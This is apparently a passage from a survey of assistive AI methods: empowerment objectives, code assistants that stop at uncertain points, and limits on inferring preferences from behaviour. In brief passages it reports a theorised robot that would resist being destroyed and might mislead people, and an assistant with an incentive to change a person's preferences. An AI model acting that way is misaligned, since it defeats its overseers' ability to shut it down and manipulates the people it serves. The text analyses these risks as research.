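Even a user who fully consents to being recorded can't consent for other people on the screen, such as those whose messages appear in a screenshot of a chat. In the 2025 email study, one participant was surprised that the statements about them mentioned friends by name. The messaging service Signal has started to block such recording. *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) announced in November that the app would restrict the AI agents built into Apple's and Google's phone systems from reading its screens, as it already does with Microsoft's Recall on Windows. A system like LongNAP would then have no record of those conversations, including any in which people say what they actually want.

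## Empowerment: helping without a model of the person's goal

LongNAP, PALM and AssistanceZero all predict what a person will do or what they want. A rival approach doesn't infer goals, and instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is how much their own actions can change what happens. For example, when boxes block a hallway, a robot can clear them without knowing where the person is going. In the wheelchair scene, a robot could make the scratching tool follow the small movements of the person's forearm, so that the person could steer it to the itch without the robot needing to know where the itch was.

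### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions $A$ and the later states $S'$ of the world, given the current state $s$:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome when the person's action is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is high when many outcomes are possible and the person's action determines which one occurs.

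Suppose a person in a room with two doors is equally likely to stay put, try the left door or try the right door. The right door is open, but a box blocks the left one. Trying the left door has the same result as staying put, so the person remains in the room two thirds of the time and reaches the room on the right the rest of the time. Knowing the action removes all 0.92 bits of uncertainty about where the person ends up, so the empowerment is 0.92 bits. If a robot moves the box, the three actions lead to three different places and the empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If the robot instead carried the person to a random room, the outcomes would vary just as much, but the person's actions wouldn't affect them and the empowerment would be zero.

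These figures depend on how often the person chooses each action, which makes them *effective* empowerment. The original definition uses the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce, which is 1 bit with the box and 1.58 bits without it. The two can differ a lot. A person who always takes the right-hand door has an effective empowerment of zero with or without the box, because their action is certain in advance.

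### AvE: counting possible futures

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) bases an assistant on empowerment and tests it with real people. In one example, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers the person's goal guesses wrong and opens B. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

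The first comparison of the two approaches used a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person. The robot can move the blocks but cannot see the person's goal. To estimate empowerment, it samples 1,000 possible futures and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct states they end in. The table gives the results for a person trapped in the middle of the grid. The step counts include only successful attempts.

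| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference works best when the list of goals is short and correct. When inference fails, the robot has put a block on the true goal. The person then waits next to the block, which gives the robot no new evidence, so neither makes progress. AssistanceZero has since inferred goals from a far larger set, so the 50% reflects the simple inference method as well as the long list.

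Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot, which couldn't see the site, adjusted the player's commands. It trained partly on a simulated pilot and partly on each participant's own games. One version of the copilot got its reward only from the game, while the other also got a bonus for empowerment, estimated from how widely the lander's position varied across ten random futures. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment version and 17% with the other. The empowerment version had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Both versions still used reward labels, because they trained on whether each landing succeeded.

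If the bonus had too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented it from landing, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere, while landing ends the game and leaves the player no options.

### Estimating empowerment by contrast

Sampling random futures works poorly when many outcomes are possible. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. The method trains two scoring functions on recorded interaction. Both receive the current state, the robot's action and a possible later state, but only one also receives the person's action. Each is trained contrastively, which means it learns to distinguish the later state that actually occurred from states that followed other moments.

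After training, the difference between the two scores is, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)},$$

where $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps ahead. This measures how much the person's action raised the probability of what followed. In the room with two open doors, going left raises the probability of reaching the left-hand room from one third to 1, which gives $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The average of this quantity is the mutual information. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to maximise its discounted sum over time. The robot therefore has a reward, but it computes that reward from its own predictions, and nobody labels any outcomes.

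### What the 2024 theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and the reward that the person earns. They assume that the person is noisily rational, choosing an action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. They make two further assumptions:

- The person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all the ways of dividing a fixed amount of value among the states of the world.
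- Every state can eventually be reached.

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the discounted sum of effective empowerment and $J$ the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the horizon is long enough, meaning that the discount factor is close to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J.$$

The proof has two main steps. First, over a long horizon the starting point stops mattering, so a person's actions can carry information about later states only through what they reveal about the person's reward. Empowerment is therefore at most the information that actions carry about the reward. Second, actions carry much of this information only if some are worth clearly more to the person than others, and a noisily rational person then tends to choose the better ones. In this theory, an empowered person's behaviour also reveals what they want, which is the evidence that goal inference uses.

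The guarantee is only a minimum on the reward, $J \ge (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, and raising the minimum doesn't necessarily raise the reward. With $\mathcal{E} = 1$, the minimum is 0.27 when $\beta$ is 10 but 0.14 when $\beta$ is 20, so the guarantee is weaker for people who choose well. The theorem also concerns an average over people who want many different things, so it gives no guarantee for one particular person, or for a population in which most people want the same few outcomes. The second assumption is doubtful wherever something irreversible can happen, such as an injury. The experiments were also far from the long-horizon limit, since the standard policy used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives most of the weight to roughly the next ten steps.

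### Results in a grid and a kitchen

On the AvE grid with two blocks, the contrastive method eventually did about as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it earned much more reward than AvE, which did worse than a robot acting at random.

Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, the cooking game used to test TALENTS, pairing it with a program that imitates human players. Reward inference, one of the rival methods, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

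| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method led in all three kitchens, by more than its margins of error. In Cramped Room, its lead over the random helper equals about one extra soup per game. These are good results for a helper that never receives the score, but the table includes no helper trained on the score, such as those compared with TALENTS, so it doesn't show how much performance the new method loses by not using the score.

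In one game, the partner put an onion in an empty pot while another pot was nearly full. The helper added its own onion to the partner's pot. Filling the nearly full pot would probably have produced a soup sooner, but the helper's reward favoured making the partner's choice affect the outcome.

### Empower: finish the obvious part, then stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, October 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants. Its method, Empower, addresses a common annoyance in which a programmer accepts a long block of code from an assistant and then has to find and fix the one wrong assumption in it.

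Empower trains a language model to complete code only while the code stays predictable. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how likely each of the following tokens was. It then keeps the longest continuation whose cumulative probability stays above a threshold:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) > 2^{-\eta} \,\}.$$

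Here $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ sets the threshold. The assistant learns to write those $i^*$ tokens and then stop.

Suppose a programmer has typed "for" and the program continues with "i", "in", "range(" and "n", which have invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the threshold is 0.5.

| Tokens suggested | Cumulative probability | Above 0.5? |
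|---|---|---|
| i | 0.9 | Yes |
| i in | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Yes |
| i in range( | 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648 | Yes |
| i in range(n | 0.648 × 0.3 = 0.194 | No |

The training example is therefore the three-token suggestion "i in range(". The programmer decides how far the loop should run.

An inequality links predictability to empowerment. The mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that token, so a predictable token gives the programmer little control. If the assistant writes the predictable tokens, the programmer's next keystroke comes at a point where it matters more. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much control. The choice between "total" and "result" as a variable name may be hard to predict and make almost no difference to the program, yet Empower would stop there too.

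Empower doesn't need a model of the person's goal, but it still predicts human behaviour to decide when to leave the choice to them. A similar rule saved the Minecraft player almost nothing, but it may work better for code, where one accepted suggestion can replace many keystrokes.

The training uses no reward labels. However, the assistant learned from programs that Gemma 3, a language model, wrote when attempting 4,138 competition problems, so its training data contains no record of where human programmers make their choices.

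### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with 18 people in a double-blind study. Each participant worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. One was trained with Empower, while the other did not have this training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

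| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, although participants still rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. Only 61% of participants found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

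Participants accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from the other assistant, based on multiplying the number of suggestions by the acceptance rate. Since Empower didn't write more of their code, they seem to have liked it because it interrupted less and left less to clean up. The study can't show whether stopping at the right place mattered or whether shorter, rarer suggestions would have been enough. It also didn't measure whether people solved the problem faster.

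With $\eta = 4$, the threshold was about 0.06, much lower than in the worked example, so the assistant would have gone on to suggest "n" as well. The team chose this setting after a pilot study in which participants tended to prefer it. A few human comparisons, which count as reward labels, therefore helped set one number in the system.

### Simulated programmers

In a larger test, a language model simulated the programmer on 554 competition problems. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The main baseline was the same assistant fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens of the programs, wherever that ended. The table shows the share of problems solved, with standard errors of one to two percentage points.

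| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | Best untrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

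Empower did best in every row. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the improvements over the 20-token version range from 31% to 191% and average about 108%. In the fifth row, Empower's lead over the untrained assistant is within the margin of error.

The test is hard to interpret for two reasons. The simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was written, so every accepted mistake was permanent, which favours a cautious assistant. There are also no results for the programmer working alone, which matters because the programmers were larger models than the assistants, and some assistants may have made their results worse.

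### Leaving a blank

In *From Guessing to Placeholding* (April 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues proposed an assistant that leaves a placeholder where it is unsure and continues instead of stopping. The loop above might become "for i in range(▢):", with a blank for the user to fill in. In 3 million logged interactions with an ordinary completion tool, they found that 61% of suggestions were nearly right, meaning that users either edited them after accepting them or rejected them and then typed something very similar.

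The rule compares the user's effort in filling a blank, $C_P$, with the effort of correcting a wrong guess, $C_H$. A blank is better whenever the model's confidence is below $1 - C_P/C_H$. For example, if a correction takes four times as much effort as filling a blank, the assistant should guess only when it is at least 75% confident. This method reduced the expected editing effort by 19% to 50%. Unlike Empower, it trains on a reward, which the designers calculate from assumed effort levels, and it learns from records of real users' edits.

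### When a person wants fewer options

Sometimes people want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that protected the family's options might work against that decision. The hovering lunar lander is a small version of the same problem. Similarly, a programmer who just wants a working function may not care to make every choice in it.

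Effective empowerment is a partial reply, because it counts only the options that people use. But it works poorly for people with fixed habits. Someone who always takes the same door has an effective empowerment of zero, so the robot gains nothing by keeping that door clear.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a different reply. They measure a person's power by how reliably the person could attain each possible goal:

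$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2,$$

where $C_g$ is the probability of attaining goal $g$ if the person wanted it, reduced for delay. Being certain of any one of eight goals gives 3 bits. Extra options can lower this number, because people make more mistakes when they choose from a long menu. Suppose someone picks the option they want with probability $e^2/(e^2 + k - 1)$ from a menu of $k$. With 6 options, they succeed 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits of power. With 20 options, they succeed 28% of the time and have only 0.65 bits. A robot maximising this measure would therefore offer about six.

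This deals with menus that are too long, but a person who wants only one thing still gets six options. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot compromise by giving more weight to the goals that the person's behaviour makes likely. Du and colleagues also recommended combining the two approaches. Both proposals require the robot to infer goals again, although a wrong guess would do less harm if the robot also kept other options open.

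### Other people in the room

Helping one person may reduce other people's control, which matters particularly in home care. Henry Evans, who used a robot to scratch his own face in 2011, has said that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) quote this remark in *When Empowerment Disempowers* and test the problem in small grids with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander don't compete, since both can occupy the same goal square, but an assistant that increased the user's empowerment sometimes pushed a box into the hallway that the bystander needed.

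A 2026 revision of the paper covers 400 randomly generated layouts and adds an assistant that pursues the user's goal. The table shows how often each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
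| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm is therefore not specific to empowerment. Pursuing the user's goal was no better for bystanders in the first two rows and much worse in the last two. The revision calls this method goal inference, but its appendix indicates that the assistant was given the goal, so better inference wouldn't have protected the bystander. The exact rates mean little outside these grids, partly because the layout generator is designed to trap the user while keeping the bystander's path clear.

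One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

A sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by combining individual powers $I_h$ into

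$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the person with the least power. Take $\xi = 1$ and two people. If each has 2 bits, $P$ is 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the sum is the same but $P$ falls to 0.68, and no increase in the first person's power can bring it back to 1.

They acknowledge that a robot maximising this measure might behave badly in other ways. It would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. The proposal is still theoretical, and like shared autonomy it needs a model of how people would act for each goal they might have.

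## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal about preferences

Any system that infers goals from actions needs a model of how the two are connected, which somebody has to supply because it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this even for an observer who already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works.

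### Three explanations of one arm

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is the process, biases included, that turns the reward into a policy. A planner and reward fit the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Suppose the person in the wheelchair always raises their forearm when the scratching tool nears their wrist and pulls it away when the tool nears their elbow. At least three pairs fit this behaviour.

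| What the person wants | How they choose | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| A scratch at the wrist ($R$) | Sensibly ($p$) | Scratch the wrist |
| No scratch at the wrist ($-R$) | Always the worst action ($-p$) | Keep away from the wrist |
| Nothing (reward 0 everywhere) | By reflex, whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |

The second row fits because the two reversals cancel: $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. All three explanations predict every movement correctly in every situation, so more observation can't distinguish them. The usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning is milder, because watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments can largely remove it.

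This kind of tie matters for an assistant because it has to act on the reward it infers, and the different rewards in the table would lead it to act differently. In physics, the tie would hardly matter. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

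Scientists usually break ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that this doesn't pick out the right pair:

1. Running any fitting planner on its reward produces the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
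2. The pair with no preferences consists of that program and a few extra instructions, so it is close to the minimum.
3. The reversed pair is the correct pair with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the correct one.

The correct pair is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to contain information about which actions are mistakes. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct pair is much longer but don't prove it. Their result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this claim.

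The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct pair is a single symbol. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Most importantly, the theorem assumes nothing about how people turn wants into actions. To avoid its conclusion, an observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour.

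People often make such assumptions about each other. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. Someone who could look inside Alice's head could settle the question only if they already knew what each of her thoughts represented.

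### Which way is the target?

In PALM's reaching task, the same push can indicate different targets. Under the task's rule, a push to the north means that the target lies to the east, but for someone who pushes towards what they want, it means that the target lies to the north. PALM's prediction loss compares predicted pushes with real ones and has no term for the target's position, so even perfect predictions don't show which reading is correct.

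The robot uses the reward in training to learn how to respond to a person's push. When it moves a simulated person east and the reward rises, its policy learns to go clockwise from the push. The policy can also learn this rule by imitating an expert that can see the target.

Suppose a new patient pushes straight towards the target, and the robot has learned the training rule perfectly. It moves the patient at a right angle to every push, so it carries them in a circle around the target without getting any closer. Test-time adaptation wouldn't correct this, because it only improves the predictions of the pushes, which may already be accurate. The tests by He and colleagues couldn't expose the problem, because all their simulated people followed the same rule.

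Pushes from several positions would provide a clue. If the target is a fixed point, pushes towards it converge there, while pushes at right angles to its direction circle around it. But this only locates a point that matters to the person, because someone who wanted to stay away from that point could push in the same way.

### Learning how people go wrong

Many human mistakes are systematic, so an observer who makes the obvious assumption about the planner, that people act well apart from random mistakes, can infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An assistant with the wrong model of this mistake might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft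 so that the student can write it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, with just enough assumptions to avoid the impossibility result. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The test used simulated people in 14 × 14 mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One person acted optimally and five had biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Another six were noisy versions of these. Each learning method received 8,000 examples of a person's behaviour. The method with known rewards also received the reward for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

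| Method | People without noise | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 87% | 86% |
| Learn the planner with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Assume optimality, with an exact planner | 96% | 48% |

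All but the last method use a neural network that only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. That is true for people whose behaviour has no noise, where the exact planner did best. But the exact planner did badly with noisy people, for whom its assumption was wrong.

The method with no starting assumption is the most relevant to next-action prediction. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of actions in mazes with rearranged walls, more than any other method, but recovered only 3% of the reward. The exact planner recovered 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of the actions. Ties between equally good actions make high accuracy difficult for every method here. Even so, a developer choosing by prediction accuracy would have picked the method that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

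### Models that are almost right

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that small errors in the observer's model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rewards are opposites. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more.

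The discounting result comes from a kind of reward that cancels itself out. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The person gains $\Phi$ on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so the best behaviour doesn't change. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.91$ therefore can't tell whether the person's reward contains such a term. But suppose that the person's true factor is 0.90. The same term then equals

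$$\big[0.90\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracket cancels out over time, but the remainder is a bonus for reaching $s'$. If $\Phi(s')$ is 1,000, the bonus is 10, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. Reducing the error in $\gamma$ doesn't help, because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. Suppose a noisily rational person values option A 0.01 more than B, and so chooses A 50.25% of the time. Someone who values B 0.01 more chooses A 49.75% of the time. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point could mistake one person for the other. Giving the person the wrong option would leave them only 0.01 worse off. But Skalse and Abate's measure rescales rewards, which removes the strength of the preference, so it counts this mistake as the largest possible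 error.

An observer who misjudges how noisy a person's choices are gets the size of the reward wrong but still gets the order of the person's preferences right. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may also help. If the only candidates are versions of Erickson and colleagues' scratching formula with the itch at different spots, none of them can include a term like $\Phi$. But the restriction does harm if what the person wants isn't among the candidates.

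### Inferring habits when the goal is known

PALM relies on a population of simulated people with a shared way of acting, and infers what each one needs. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead assumes that the person's reward is known and infers the person's habits and systematic errors.

The usual model of a noisily rational person treats each deviation as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan's example is someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although B is shorter. The usual model still predicts B for the fifth day. Their alternative assigns a probability to each whole policy:

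$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy earns on average and a higher $\beta$ means a more rational person. Good policies are likelier, but a person who has one bad habit will probably keep it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people take A on 95% of days and the rest take B on 95% of days. After one walk along A, the probability that this person is an A-walker is 68%, and after two it is 98%.

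To represent so many policies, Laidlaw and Dragan use a network that takes the current state and a latent code $z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and outputs a probability for each action. Each code defines one policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward while keeping them varied. To predict a new person's actions, a program can estimate their code from what they have done so far. In a second approach, which worked better, 50,000 sampled policies each played a game, and a transformer learned from the recordings to predict the next action from earlier ones. Both approaches require a known reward but no human data.

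Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well models predicted people's actions in recordings of pairs playing Overcooked, in games of about three minutes. The usual noisily rational model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Their new model did almost as well as one that had learned from other people's games. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which raises the score of any model that predicts standing still. Without those actions, the usual model did better, but still worse than the other two.

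Helpers trained with partners from the new model also scored consistently higher than those trained with partners from the usual model, although their test partner was a program that imitated human players. A version of the helper with a memory of its partner's actions did about as well as one without, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from adapting to individuals. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes a simpler extension that lets a person's rationality vary from state to state.

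Systematic errors can even be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with two possible rewards beyond it. A rational person backs away whichever reward they prefer, so the move reveals nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward. An observer can infer the preference from this move only if they know the person is an optimist.

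### Predicting people with and without goals

Since every model of human goals is somewhat wrong, a developer might prefer a black-box model that predicts actions without representing goals. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. A robot car is in the middle lane of three, and trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. A simulated human driver is behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by merging in front of the human driver and getting them to make room, so it has to predict how they will react to its movements.

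The goal-based model assumes the driver plans ahead to maximise a weighted sum of features, such as making progress and keeping away from other cars. It infers the weights of these features. The black-box model is a neural network with three layers of 128 units that predicts the driver's next moves from recent history and the robot's plan. Both models began with data from the driver alone on the road.

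When its assumptions were exactly right, the goal-based model needed the least data. More recordings of the driver reacting to other cars didn't improve the black box. Data collected with the robot at the wheel improved it only when combined with data from drives in which the robot already behaved ideally. Part of the difficulty is that a robot acting on a predictor ends up in situations that the recordings don't cover. Over a drive of $T$ steps, the resulting errors can grow with $T^2$, so a drive twice as long can have four times the error. PALM avoids some of this problem by collecting new episodes as its robot improves.

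Swamy and colleagues then made the simulated driver break the goal-based model's assumptions. The model still helped the robot, partly because its wrong predictions happened to suit a robot that plans only a few steps ahead. It also transferred better to new situations. These results come from one task with a simulated driver. In an earlier task, where the robot wanted a driver to move out of its way, most wrong predictions led to the right plan anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence that goal-based models can save data, but weaker evidence that they are safe to use when wrong.

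### People who are still learning

All these models assume that people act in a fixed way, but someone who has just received a robot arm or joined a film service is still finding out what works and what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (May 2026) worked out what an observer can infer from such a person's actions when the person's reward stays the same throughout and the observer cannot see the rewards they receive.

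One version assumes only that the person's average regret, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict that the person's latest choice is their favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions over $T$ choices is at most $1 + f(T)$, where $f(T)$ bounds the person's own regret. For example, if $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$ and the person chooses 400 films, the total loss is at most 21, or about 0.05 per film. If the best choice depends on the situation, the bound is the number of possible situations plus $f(T)$.

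The observer can learn little more than which option a person likes best. Someone who watches only thrillers may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may like every genre equally. Neither person has any regret, so no method can reliably tell them apart, and the error in the estimated reward grows in proportion to $T$. A service that has run out of thrillers would have no basis for choosing what to suggest.

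The other version assumes that the person chooses noisily, picking each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is their current estimate of its reward. It also assumes that this estimate approaches the true reward. Their less frequent choices then reveal the rest of their preferences. If someone picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and $\beta$ is 1, thrillers are worth $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ more to them than comedies, and comedies $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ more than documentaries.

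If the person learns fast enough, the total error of this method grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the average error. The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option, and it is weak when some choices are very rare. The observer also has to know $\beta$. It is still unknown whether similar guarantees hold for two other measures of error, including the loss from acting on the predictions. These results are theoretical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave more realistic models of human limits to future work.

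### When the help changes the evidence

An observer who also helps can alter the behaviour they are learning from. If the scratching robot holds its tool in the wrong place, the patient may eventually give up and lie still, which looks the same as satisfaction. If an assistant opens a procrastinator's favourite videos for them, it then counts another evening of videos as evidence that its prediction was right.

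Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme case in an appendix. An assistant can leave a person alone or change them so that they pursue a different reward. If it changes them, their later behaviour could mean that they now want the new reward and the assistant is helping them get it, or that they still want what they always wanted and the assistant has overridden that preference.

An assistant that is unsure which account is right may gain by interfering. Suppose that the person's original preferences are worth 10 if the assistant leaves them alone. After the change, they would pursue something easy to satisfy, worth 100 if it counts as their real preference, while their original preferences would still be satisfied to a value of 8. If the assistant gives the new preference a 5% chance of being real, interfering is worth

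$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 8 = 12.6,$$

which is more than 10. The numbers are invented, but the incentive exists whenever an assistant can create wants that are easy to satisfy.

An assistant that sometimes held back and watched what the person did unaided would learn how much its help changes their behaviour, but not which behaviour reflects their preferences. Unaided behaviour seems the safer guide when an assistant has been pushing someone towards videos, but a person with quadriplegia may be able to do what they want only when a robot helps.

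### What a little outside knowledge makes possible

The impossibility result applies to an observer who knows only the observed behaviour. Designers usually also know other things, such as the shared goal in Overcooked or how people with each itch behave in PALM's simulator.

Knowledge about a population can be useful even when it leaves one person's preference uncertain. Suppose that 80% of patients push at a right angle to the target, as in PALM's training, and 20% push towards it. If a patient pushes north, there is an 80% chance that the target is to the east and a 20% chance that it is to the north. These probabilities stay the same if the patient pushes north a hundred more times from the same spot, because both kinds of patient would do that.

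A single question can do more than those hundred pushes. The robot asks whether the target is to the east, and the patient says no. If patients answer correctly 95% of the time, the probability that the target is to the north rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.83.$$

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) introduces a way for a robot to choose such questions after watching a person demonstrate a task. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot works out which aspects of the task the demonstrations covered well. It keeps what it inferred about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the distance to the person, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, don't matter. It then shows the user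 two movements that differ in the aspects it is unsure about, tells them which aspects to focus on, and asks which movement they prefer.

In simulations that started from ten demonstrations and let the robot ask only a few questions, discarding unreliable inferences improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method for choosing questions. In a study with people, this step and the explanations both significantly improved the inferred reward, and they worked better together.

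These comparisons are reward labels, so a robot that asks for them no longer learns from ordinary behaviour alone. Answers are also behaviour, and someone who always named the option they liked less would teach the robot the reverse of their preferences. The method therefore still has to assume that people mostly choose the option they prefer, but this normative assumption is much easier to defend than one about what a small forearm movement means.
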